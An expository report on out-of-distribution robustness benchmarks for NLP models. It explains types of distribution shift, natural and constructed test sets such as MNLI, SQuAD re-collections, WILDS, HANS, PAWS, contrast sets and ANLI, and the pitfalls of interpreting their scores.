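# Out-of-distribution robustness benchmarks for NLP models

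## What it means to test a language model out of distribution

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Most NLP systems today are language models, which are neural networks that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Researchers track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs with known correct answers. They usually make a benchmark by collecting examples of a task and splitting them at random into a training set and a test set, so the test text closely resembles the training text. An out-of-distribution benchmark keeps the same task but takes the test text from a different source, to measure how much of the model's skill carries over.

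Interest in out-of-distribution tests grew because scores on random splits rose quickly. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, many studies found top-scoring models that did much worse on another genre of text or relied on simple heuristics.

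A company that wants to sort customers' comments into positive, negative and neutral might train a classifier on product reviews, because it has plenty of labelled ones, and then use it on tweets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran roughly this experiment in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They trained T5-large, a language model from Google, on 30,000 Amazon reviews. It scored 90.94 out of 100 on other Amazon reviews, but only 49.90 on tweets from SemEval, a series of NLP competitions. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33.

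Several quite different things could produce the 41-point fall, so it may only partly measure the model's lack of robustness.

### Distributions and how they shift

In this setting, a distribution is a joint probability P(X, Y) over input texts X and labels Y. It specifies which texts occur, how often, and with what label. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define "domain", a word NLP researchers otherwise apply loosely to topic, style, genre or medium. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they pose the same task but come from a different distribution. Any difference between the two joint distributions is a distribution shift.

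The joint probability factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The main types of shift differ in which factor moves and which one stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, tweets have hashtags, slang and odd spelling that product reviews mostly lack, but someone who knows what "positive" means for reviews could label tweets by the same rule.

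In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. For a text example, suppose 80% of a shop's reviews are positive and 20% are negative, and some say only "arrived on Tuesday", a phrase equally common in both groups. A classifier learns to call those reviews positive and is right 80% of the time. If a faulty batch then reduces the share of positive reviews to 40%, the same guess is wrong 60% of the time, even though happy and angry customers still write as they did before.

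Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same text should get a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A change in annotation rules has the same effect, for instance if one team marks sarcasm as negative and another as neutral. Terminology varies, and Hupkes and colleagues call this change "label shift", so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. Concept shift is also awkward to test, because it is unclear what a model should do with an input whose correct label has changed. One remedy is to add the missing context to the input. If the text begins with "mascara review", P(Y | X) can stay fixed, and only the inputs have changed.

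Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Moving from Amazon to Twitter changes the vocabulary, very likely changes the share of neutral texts, and brings in different annotators. Hupkes and colleagues follow convention in treating a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same, though they acknowledge that the labelling may change too. They also found many studies in which researchers assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for one.

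No model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Every OOD benchmark therefore depends on a judgement that the two distributions share something important, usually the task itself.

### How a model learns the task, and what else it learns

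Developers first pretrain a modern language model on a huge body of general text. There are then two common ways to get it to do a particular task.

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The plain version, vanilla fine-tuning, adds no robustness method. It is also called empirical risk minimization, because it looks for the model f with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

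(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the right label. In-context learning leaves the weights alone. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by the new input, and the model continues the pattern. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, presents both as ways of adapting a model to a domain that its earlier training did not cover.

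What "out of distribution" refers to depends on whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted. In Calderon and colleagues' setup, the shift for a fine-tuned model is between the labelled training data and the test data. For a prompted model, it is between the examples in the prompt and the test data. A handful of tweets in a prompt influences a model much less than 30,000 reviews in training, so the same test set can be a severe shift for one kind of model and a mild one for the other.

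Minimizing average loss rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I like this movie". The word "like" makes the sentence positive, but if most movie reviews in the training data are positive, "movie" also predicts the label, and a model may come to rely on it. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

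A well-documented case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators who had to write contradictions often just negated the premise. Models then learned to link words like "no" and "never" with the contradiction label, and could often predict the correct label without the premise.

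ID test data can't reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the same annotators produced the test half and the shortcut works there too. The ID score therefore mixes skill at the task with skill at the dataset, and testing on a different dataset helps separate them. This is probably the best argument for OOD testing, even for someone who never plans to use a model on unfamiliar text.

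### Handling a shift is different from noticing one

OOD generalization means giving the right answer on inputs that do not come from the training distribution, with no further training on the new data. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, express robustness in this sense as accuracy on pairs (x′, y′) from a distribution D′ that differs from the training distribution D. OOD detection, a related problem with a large literature, aims to flag such inputs so that the system can abstain or ask a person. The rest of this report covers only generalization.

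Two datasets can be entirely distinguishable without the difference making the task much harder. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared SST-2 and IMDb, two collections of movie reviews that differ mainly in length. A simple classifier trained on examples from both could tell them apart perfectly just by looking at which words occurred. Yet a sentiment model trained on SST-2 scored 93.8 on its own test data and 92.0 on IMDb. The drop was larger for a model trained on IMDb, from 95.5 on its own test data to 89.2 on SST-2, so how much harder the task gets also depends on which dataset the model trained on.

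### Three ways a benchmark can mislead

**The shift is too weak.** Yuan and colleagues tested their Amazon-trained model on several other sentiment datasets, four of which are enough to show this problem.

| Test set | Text | Score | Difference from Amazon (90.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Movie reviews | 92.69 | +1.75 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 89.25 | −1.69 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | −41.04 |
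| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 47.38 | −43.56 |

The same model can look robust or fragile depending on which datasets a benchmark includes. If the benchmark consisted of IMDb and Yelp, the average OOD score would be 90.97, slightly above the ID score. With SemEval and DynaSent instead, the average would be 48.64, a loss of 42 points. Averaging all four datasets gives a loss of about 21 points, which mostly reflects how many easy datasets were included. IMDb is especially easy because it has no neutral reviews, and neutral is the hardest label to get right.

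The field has no settled definition of OOD data. Yang and colleagues first count any difference between the training and test distributions, but for text classification they also require a significant loss of performance. IMDb is OOD for a model trained on Amazon reviews under the broader definition but not the narrower one, because the model's performance doesn't drop significantly. The broader definition seems better, because if OOD data had to cause a significant loss, no model could be robust to it. But under it, OOD data isn't necessarily difficult, so researchers have to measure its difficulty separately.

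A model may score low on text from a new domain because that text is difficult. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 90 on its original domain and 75 on a new one. The 15-point fall is the source drop. The target drop is the model's shortfall against a model trained on the new domain. If that second model would score 80, the target drop is 5 points. If it would score only 70, the original model outperforms it. Most studies report only the source drop.

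Some of T5-large's 41-point fall from Amazon reviews to tweets probably has little to do with the shift, because tweets are short and often ambiguous, and their labels may be noisier. Two OpenAI models that Yuan and colleagues prompted, without fine-tuning them on Amazon reviews, also did worse on the tweets. Given instructions but no worked examples, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 83 and 86 on Amazon but only 67 and 68 on the tweets. It is hard to say from these scores how much of T5-large's fall is unrelated to the shift, because nobody knows how many Amazon reviews were in the OpenAI models' pretraining data.

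**The data may not be new to the model.** It is often hard to say what counts as new for a model pretrained on much of the public web, though it was easy when a model's only relevant training was on 30,000 known reviews. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, describes the line between familiar and unfamiliar data as increasingly blurred, especially because companies often don't disclose their training sources.

 

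*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. That data can even include copies of test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found reworded equivalents of test items in one model's training data, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents public models that reproduce whole test items that were not in their prompts.

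Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results, writing that the only confirmed shift for large language models is one of time, where the test text appeared after the pretraining data were collected. Another approach is to control the training completely. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, then added typos to a chosen share of the words. This makes it about as certain as possible that the typos are new to the model, but both the model and the shift are very simple.

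These errors bias results in different directions. Weak shifts and familiar test data make a model look more robust than it is, while a hard target makes it look less robust. A benchmark can have all three problems at once and still produce a plausible average.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at the problem from several directions, and each kind of study leaves something open.

- Natural test sets apply the same task to text from another source or period. They are realistic, but many things change at once.
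- Constructed tests contain examples that people or programs wrote, altered or selected to expose a suspected weakness. They can isolate a cause, though not how often it matters in ordinary use.
- Rule-based selection screens existing datasets for dissimilarity and difficulty before admitting them, as Yuan and colleagues did for their benchmark suite, BOSS.
- Method comparisons train the same model in different ways and check whether any of them beats vanilla fine-tuning on shifted data.
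- Correlations across many models show how far a better ID score goes along with a better OOD score.
- Theory works out when such a correlation should hold and when it should break, under assumptions that real text may not meet.
- Tests of large language models compare prompting with fine-tuning on shifted data, and have to contend with pretraining data that outsiders often can't inspect.

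## Natural shifts: the same task on new text

The simplest way to make a shifted test set is to split an existing dataset by metadata such as genre, reviewed product, author or date, then train on some groups and test on the others. One team usually labelled the whole dataset under one set of instructions, so the labelling should be about the same in both parts. A more expensive way is to collect new text from another source and pay annotators to repeat a published dataset's procedure, which lets researchers choose how the text changes. Researchers also pair two existing datasets for the same task, such as the movie reviews in SST-2 and IMDb, but then the annotation usually changes along with the text.

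### Unseen genres in MNLI

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, split by genre. The premises come from ten genres of American English. The training data cover five: fiction, government documents, the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test data: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short articles about linguistics. A model gets a "matched" score on new sentences from the training genres and a "mismatched" score on sentences from the other five.

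The procedure was nearly the same for every genre. A worker read a premise and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common in every genre, which removes most label shift. Four other workers then relabelled each test pair. The instructions had five versions, slightly tailored to the genre, but individual labels agreed with the majority 87% to 90% of the time in all ten genres.

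The shift barely reduced accuracy. ESIM, one of the best models at the time, scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Its lowest score was 67.9% on Slate, even though it had trained on that genre. It scored above 71% on every genre absent from its training data.

Williams and colleagues expected the gap to grow as models got better at fitting the training genres. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on the telephone conversations alone, and their results in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) show little sign of that growth. Google's BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, scored between 89.4% and 90.0% on all three.

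Image captions were a much bigger change. SNLI, an older dataset that a different team collected in largely the same way, takes all its premises from captions, and the MNLI-trained ESIM scored only 60.7% on it. That is a source drop of 11.6 points. But an ESIM trained on SNLI itself scored 86.7%, so the target drop is 26 points. Captions are short and concrete, and the ease of the test set seems to hide more than half the loss. (SNLI also has more training data than MNLI, so the 26 points may slightly overstate the effect of the new text.)

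MNLI pairs that contain a negation are contradictions 48% of the time, compared with about a third of pairs overall. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for seen and unseen genres, so this negation shortcut probably works on both. ESIM's tiny gap between seen and unseen genres is good evidence that its skill didn't depend on genre, but much weaker evidence that the skill was language understanding.

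### Collecting SQuAD again

A split can only use text that is already in the dataset. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, took the expensive route and made four new test sets for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD example has a passage from Wikipedia, a question about it, and an answer that is a stretch of words in the passage. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlap:

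F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "11" and the model gives "11 kids", then P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 2/3, or about 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Miller and colleagues drew the new passages from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, sampling them to match the passage lengths in SQuAD. The new crowdworkers had the same interface, instructions, required qualifications, time per task, and inflation-adjusted pay as SQuAD's original crowdworkers. There were still small differences, such as giving workers at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article.

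The new Wikipedia set serves as a control. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. The change in a model's average loss L then splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S − L_D measures overfitting to the old test set, which can happen when developers spend years choosing the models that score best on it. L_D − L_D′ is the effect of the distribution shift. L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error from the new questions, and is small when there are thousands of them. If the new text is also from Wikipedia, D′ is almost the same as D, so a large drop would point to overfitting or a flaw in the repeated procedure. Miller and colleagues found an average difference of only about 1.5 points in this case across more than 100 models, so most of any larger drop on the other sets should come from the change in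 text.

| New test set | Average drop across models | Drop for BERT-Large | Drop for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

All drops are in F1 points relative to the original SQuAD. The human scores come from the researchers, who practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They did only 0.3 points worse on Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia passages, so the reviews can't be much harder for a careful reader. Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on the new sets, and the relationship was nearly linear, but no SQuAD model came close to the human scores on Reddit or Amazon.

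Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets had more questions of a difficult kind. About 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon ones needed world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD. To test whether such differences mattered, they reweighted models' scores on each type of question to match the new set's mix of types. This explained almost none of the drop, and sorting questions by answer type or sentence structure explained only a little. They could not explain why scores fell only slightly on newspaper articles but a lot on Reddit posts.

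A shift that is mild on average, like the one to newspaper text, can still be severe for a particular model. XLNet, which had the top SQuAD score, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times and about 40 points on exact match, which counts only answers that are right to the word. It was probably finding the right part of the passage but misjudging where the answer starts or ends. Other versions of XLNet lost much less.

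### Pretrained models on seven datasets

The drops for BERT-Large on Reddit and Amazon are smaller than the average, which fits the main finding of Hendrycks and colleagues. They split or paired seven datasets and compared older models with pretrained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. The table shows some of their results. The LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, used pretrained word vectors but had no other pretraining.

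| Task | Training text → test text | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | News headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Sentence similarity | Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment | Reviews of American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
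| Reading comprehension | CNN → Daily Mail | n/a | 53.2 → 46.7 | 71.5 → 72.2 |

The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, so the LSTM's −1.9 means its ratings had become almost unrelated to the human ones. The pretrained models lost far less on the shifts that hurt the LSTM most. RoBERTa usually lost less than BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one reason is RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data, since larger versions of the same model did not have smaller gaps.

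The size of a performance drop is hard to predict from a description of the text. Headlines and the news sentences both count as news, yet RoBERTa lost almost 16 points between them. It lost nothing between telephone conversations and letters, which look much less alike. The difference between texts does matter in some cases. BERT performed well when trained on reviews of one kind of clothing and tested on reviews of another, but poorly when trained on reviews of baby clothes and tested on reviews of music.

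The drop in reading comprehension evidently comes mostly from the Daily Mail questions being harder for BERT Base, rather than from poor robustness. The model scored 6.5 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN when trained on CNN, but it also scored lower on the Daily Mail (48.2) than on CNN (51.8) when trained on the Daily Mail. The target drop is only about 1.5 points in either direction.

### The shifts that WILDS left out

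Researchers who want a useful benchmark have good reason to discard shifts that don't affect performance, so it is hard to tell how common such shifts are. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with realistic shifts, from satellite photos to product reviews, and includes only those where standard models did substantially worse under the shift. An appendix describes some rejected candidates, including four shifts in reviews, tested with a version of BERT that predicted star ratings from the text.

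| Reviews | Training data | Test data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2000–2013 | 2014–2018 | At most 1.1 points in any year |
| Yelp | 2006–2013 | 2014–2019 | At most 3.1 points in any year |
| Yelp | 11,856 reviewers | 1,600 other reviewers | None (71.5% on new reviewers, 70.9% on familiar ones) |
| Amazon | Four product categories | Other categories | 7.8 points on clothing, 2.0 on pet supplies, smaller or none on the rest |

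The losses for years and categories are target drops, measured against models trained on the later years or on the category itself. The largest loss in the table, for clothing, barely shows up as a source drop. A model trained on books, films, home goods and electronics scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, while a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing.

Some of the category losses may also be underestimates, because the comparison models had less training data for categories with few reviews. Still, three of the four shifts caused only small losses however the results are interpreted, and so did MNLI's unseen genres. Many natural shifts probably reduce performance only slightly, at least for sentiment and inference. The average drop across the datasets included in WILDS isn't evidence against this, because Koh and colleagues chose those datasets for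 their drops.

### Splitting by date

Reviews may be unusually stable, since people praise a toaster in much the same words as they did in 2013. The subjects of the news change constantly. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five timestamped datasets, two of them text. In one, a model reads a HuffPost headline and picks one of 11 news categories. In the other, it reads the title of a paper on the preprint server arXiv and picks one of 172 subject categories.

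Each model trained on the earlier years, and its in-distribution (ID) score came from held-out examples from those years. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fell from 79.4% to 70.4% on HuffPost headlines after the 2015 cutoff, and from 53.8% to 45.9% on later paper titles. In both cases, it did best on the earliest test years. For the paper titles, recent examples seem especially useful, since a model trained on them in date order, ending with the newest, scored 50.3% on the later titles.

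In the HuffPost examples, the inputs change while the category stays the same. One technology headline from the training years is about the failure of an app in Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and a later one is about a Tesla crash that may have involved Autopilot. For the paper titles, the labelling may change too. Yao and colleagues note that work on attacking neural networks used to belong mainly to computer security and later became more common in machine learning. If similar titles now get a different category, that is concept shift, and understanding the titles better would not fix it. A split by date keeps the dataset and its format the same but doesn't guarantee that the labelling rule stayed the same.

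Like the WILDS team, Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop, so their 8 or 9 points are no more typical than the 1 to 3 points on reviews. A date cutoff in the fine-tuning data also does not restrict the pretraining data. DistilBERT came out in 2019, so its pretraining data may well include text about events from the test years, and a current model's pretraining data probably includes far more. For today's models, these experiments are a better guide to which kinds of text go out of date than to the size of the drop.

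### Averages and worst cases

Most of the scores so far are averages over a whole test set. For two of the three text datasets that Koh and colleagues did accept, nearly all of the large drops appear in scores for the parts of the test set where models do worse than average.

The exception is Py150, where a model completes Python code from software projects it has not seen. Accuracy on class and method names fell 7.5 points, from 75.4% on familiar projects to 67.9% on new ones. Koh and colleagues assigned most projects to training or testing at random, so the new ones should be about equally difficult. They also kept projects from the model's pretraining data out of the OOD test set. The drop was 4.9 points across all tokens, which include punctuation and keywords that are the same everywhere, so a broad average can understate a loss on the output users care about.

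In the Amazon dataset, the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. Average accuracy is 71.9% on these new reviewers and 74.7% on familiar ones, a drop of only 2.8 points. The headline gap of 18.1 points is between average accuracy on the new reviewers and accuracy on the reviewer at the 10th percentile (53.8%). Some of that gap is chance, because each person has only 75 test reviews. Even if the model were equally good on everyone, the 10th-percentile reviewer would come out at about 65.4%. The rest is real variation between people, though some of them may write reviews that give little indication of their star ratings.

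The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Training and test comments come from different articles on the same platform, and a DistilBERT classifier had an average accuracy of 92.2%. Koh and colleagues divided the comments into 16 overlapping groups, based on which of eight demographic identities they mention and whether they are toxic. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group averaged only 56.0%, partly because toxic comments are a minority of the training data. Sampling the two classes equally raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Human annotators may also disagree more about comments in some groups, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap the model could close.

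An ordinary test set of new comments would have given only the 92.2% average. Measuring the 56.0% on the worst group was possible only because crowdworkers had tagged the comments for the identities they mention and the dataset was big enough to have at least 500 test examples in every group. Natural text that is labelled consistently can show how a change of source affects typical performance, but it is a poor way to find the worst case, since a model can fail on nearly every sentence of some rare kind and lose less than a point of average accuracy.

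## Test sets built to make models fail

A challenge set concentrates on sentences that should expose a suspected weakness, however rare they are in ordinary text. Most of the well-known challenge sets date from 2019 and 2020, as do the models tested on them, mainly BERT and RoBERTa. The scores of those models help show what this kind of test can establish, but they are a poor guide to how current models perform.

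### Templates aimed at one shortcut

In MNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. They suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the words matched, and built a test set called HANS to test this.

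HANS consists of sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. One pattern produces the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". The words are the same, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. In other patterns it does. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". HANS has 30 patterns with 1,000 pairs each, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. Where a pattern depended on a particular use of a verb, they kept only verbs that appear with that use at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

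HANS tests whether models rely on a word-overlap shortcut, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the shortcut gives the correct answer, but scored far below the 50% chance level when the shortcut gives the wrong one. It misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped. Three older models mostly scored below 10% on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails.

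Nearly all the models' errors on HANS were in one half of the test set. Li and colleagues note that template sentences differ from ordinary text in style, but odd style should cause errors in both halves. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% compared with 92%, but did about equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%. General difficulty therefore can't explain the models' uneven errors.

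*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) targets the same shortcut in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In a large collection of question pairs from Quora, about 80% of the pairs with identical words are paraphrases. To make counterexamples, a program swapped words of the same grammatical type and kept the new sentence only if a language model scored it about as natural as the original. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected the grammar, and five raters judged each pair. The dataset keeps the pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

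BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a model that always answers "paraphrase". After Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS and still 90.5% on ordinary pairs. A simpler model that mostly ignores word order improved only from 29% to 30% on PAWS. BERT could evidently use word order, but the original training data rarely required it.

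### Small edits that change the label

A template tests for a shortcut that someone has already thought of. Editing an existing test item requires less foresight, because a small edit changes the correct answer but leaves most of the item's misleading clues in place, whatever they are.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the people who make a dataset should also edit some of its test items in this way. For an original item x, a contrast set is a sample from

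{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d is the distance between two texts, and the new label y′ usually differs from the original one. In practice, experts judge what counts as a small change. One original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the task is to put the two events in order. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order.

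Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. They also tested themselves on four of the sets, making sure that no one answered items they had personally edited.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original → edited | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
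| Quoref | Questions that depend on who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

The models lost more points than the people did on all four. The people lost almost 7 points on Quoref, which suggests that the edits made those questions somewhat harder, so the model's 15-point loss probably overstates its weakness there.

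Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets where a model gets every item right, including the original. Low consistency can look worse than it is, because a model is less likely to get two answers right than one. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on original IMDb reviews and 84.2% on edited ones. If its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right 79% of the time. Its actual consistency was 77.8%, so consistency adds little information here beyond the two accuracies.

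Consistency was more revealing for a grammar parser. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks". Changing the ending to "with great urgency" attaches it to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, so independent errors would give a consistency of 30%, but the actual figure was only 17.3%. A consistency this low would be expected if the parser usually attached the phrase to the same word regardless of its content, and Gardner and colleagues reached the same diagnosis.

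Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews without unnecessary changes. In one review, a "worst ever" scene became one of the "wildest", and a rating of 3 stars became 8. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on 1,707 original reviews, had an accuracy of 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

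The revised reviews are not inherently harder. The same kind of word-frequency classifier scored 91.2% on them when trained on revised reviews, so the target drop is 40 points, compared with a source drop of 29. But that classifier scored only 58.3% on the originals. The edits seem to have introduced regularities of their own, perhaps because workers repeatedly used words like "great" and "amazing".

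Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. BERT trained on the full SNLI dataset scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% on pairs where workers had rewritten the premise to change the label. The hypothesis stayed the same, so any clue in it to the old label was now misleading. A model given only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%.

### Writing items until a model errs

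Researchers can have people search for a model's weaknesses instead of guessing at them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for ANLI, which they introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. A model then classified the pair. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When a hypothesis fooled the model, other people checked the worker's label.

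One passage says that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction, but the model labeled it "entailment". One of the three people who checked the pair thought it was neither a contradiction nor an entailment, so even verified items can be debatable.

Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of examples, retraining or replacing the model each time. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. Only verified model errors went into the test sets. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa after training on SNLI and MNLI alone.

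| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Random guessing would score 33%. BERT scores zero in round 1 by construction, because workers in that round had to fool that same model. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI and in round 1, but lower in the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa models.

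The attacks' success rate is more informative than the score of zero. About 18% of the examples in round 1 were verified model errors, and between 8% and 9% in later rounds, so people with a financial incentive to fool the models usually failed. In the later rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so many of the rest may have been bad examples.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used a similar procedure in *Beat the AI* to make AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset in the format of SQuAD. A worker wrote a question about a passage and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question, and it won if its answer had an F1 score above 40% when compared with the worker's. Bartolo and colleagues repeated the collection with three models.

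| Model the workers had to beat | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Workers' success rate | Other people's F1 on the resulting test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 |

On SQuAD, RoBERTa's score fell short of perfect by less than a third as much as that of BiDAF, an older network. But workers still managed to write questions that RoBERTa got wrong about three quarters as often as they did for BiDAF. The SQuAD scores made the improvement look larger than it was against people trying to find mistakes. The questions that stronger models got wrong were also harder for people, even after Bartolo and colleagues removed those that none of three checkers could answer.

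DynaSent, from Potts and colleagues (2020), applies the idea to sentiment in two stages. The first stage took sentences from real reviews that a model was likely to misclassify. In the second, crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool an improved model. BOSS later used ANLI, AdversarialQA and DynaSent as test sets.

### What selecting against a model does to scores

Suppose models A and B each get 900 out of 1,000 questions right, and 20 of their 100 errors are the same. A benchmark made only of A's errors would give A a score of 0% and B a score of 80%, even though they are equally accurate. If they shared 90 errors, B would score 10%. In general,

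B's score = 1 − P(B wrong | A wrong)

so the benchmark partly measures how similar B's mistakes are to A's.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer could top the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the original model but no fewer. Selecting for failures can also remove whole skills from the test if the original model got the items that required them right.

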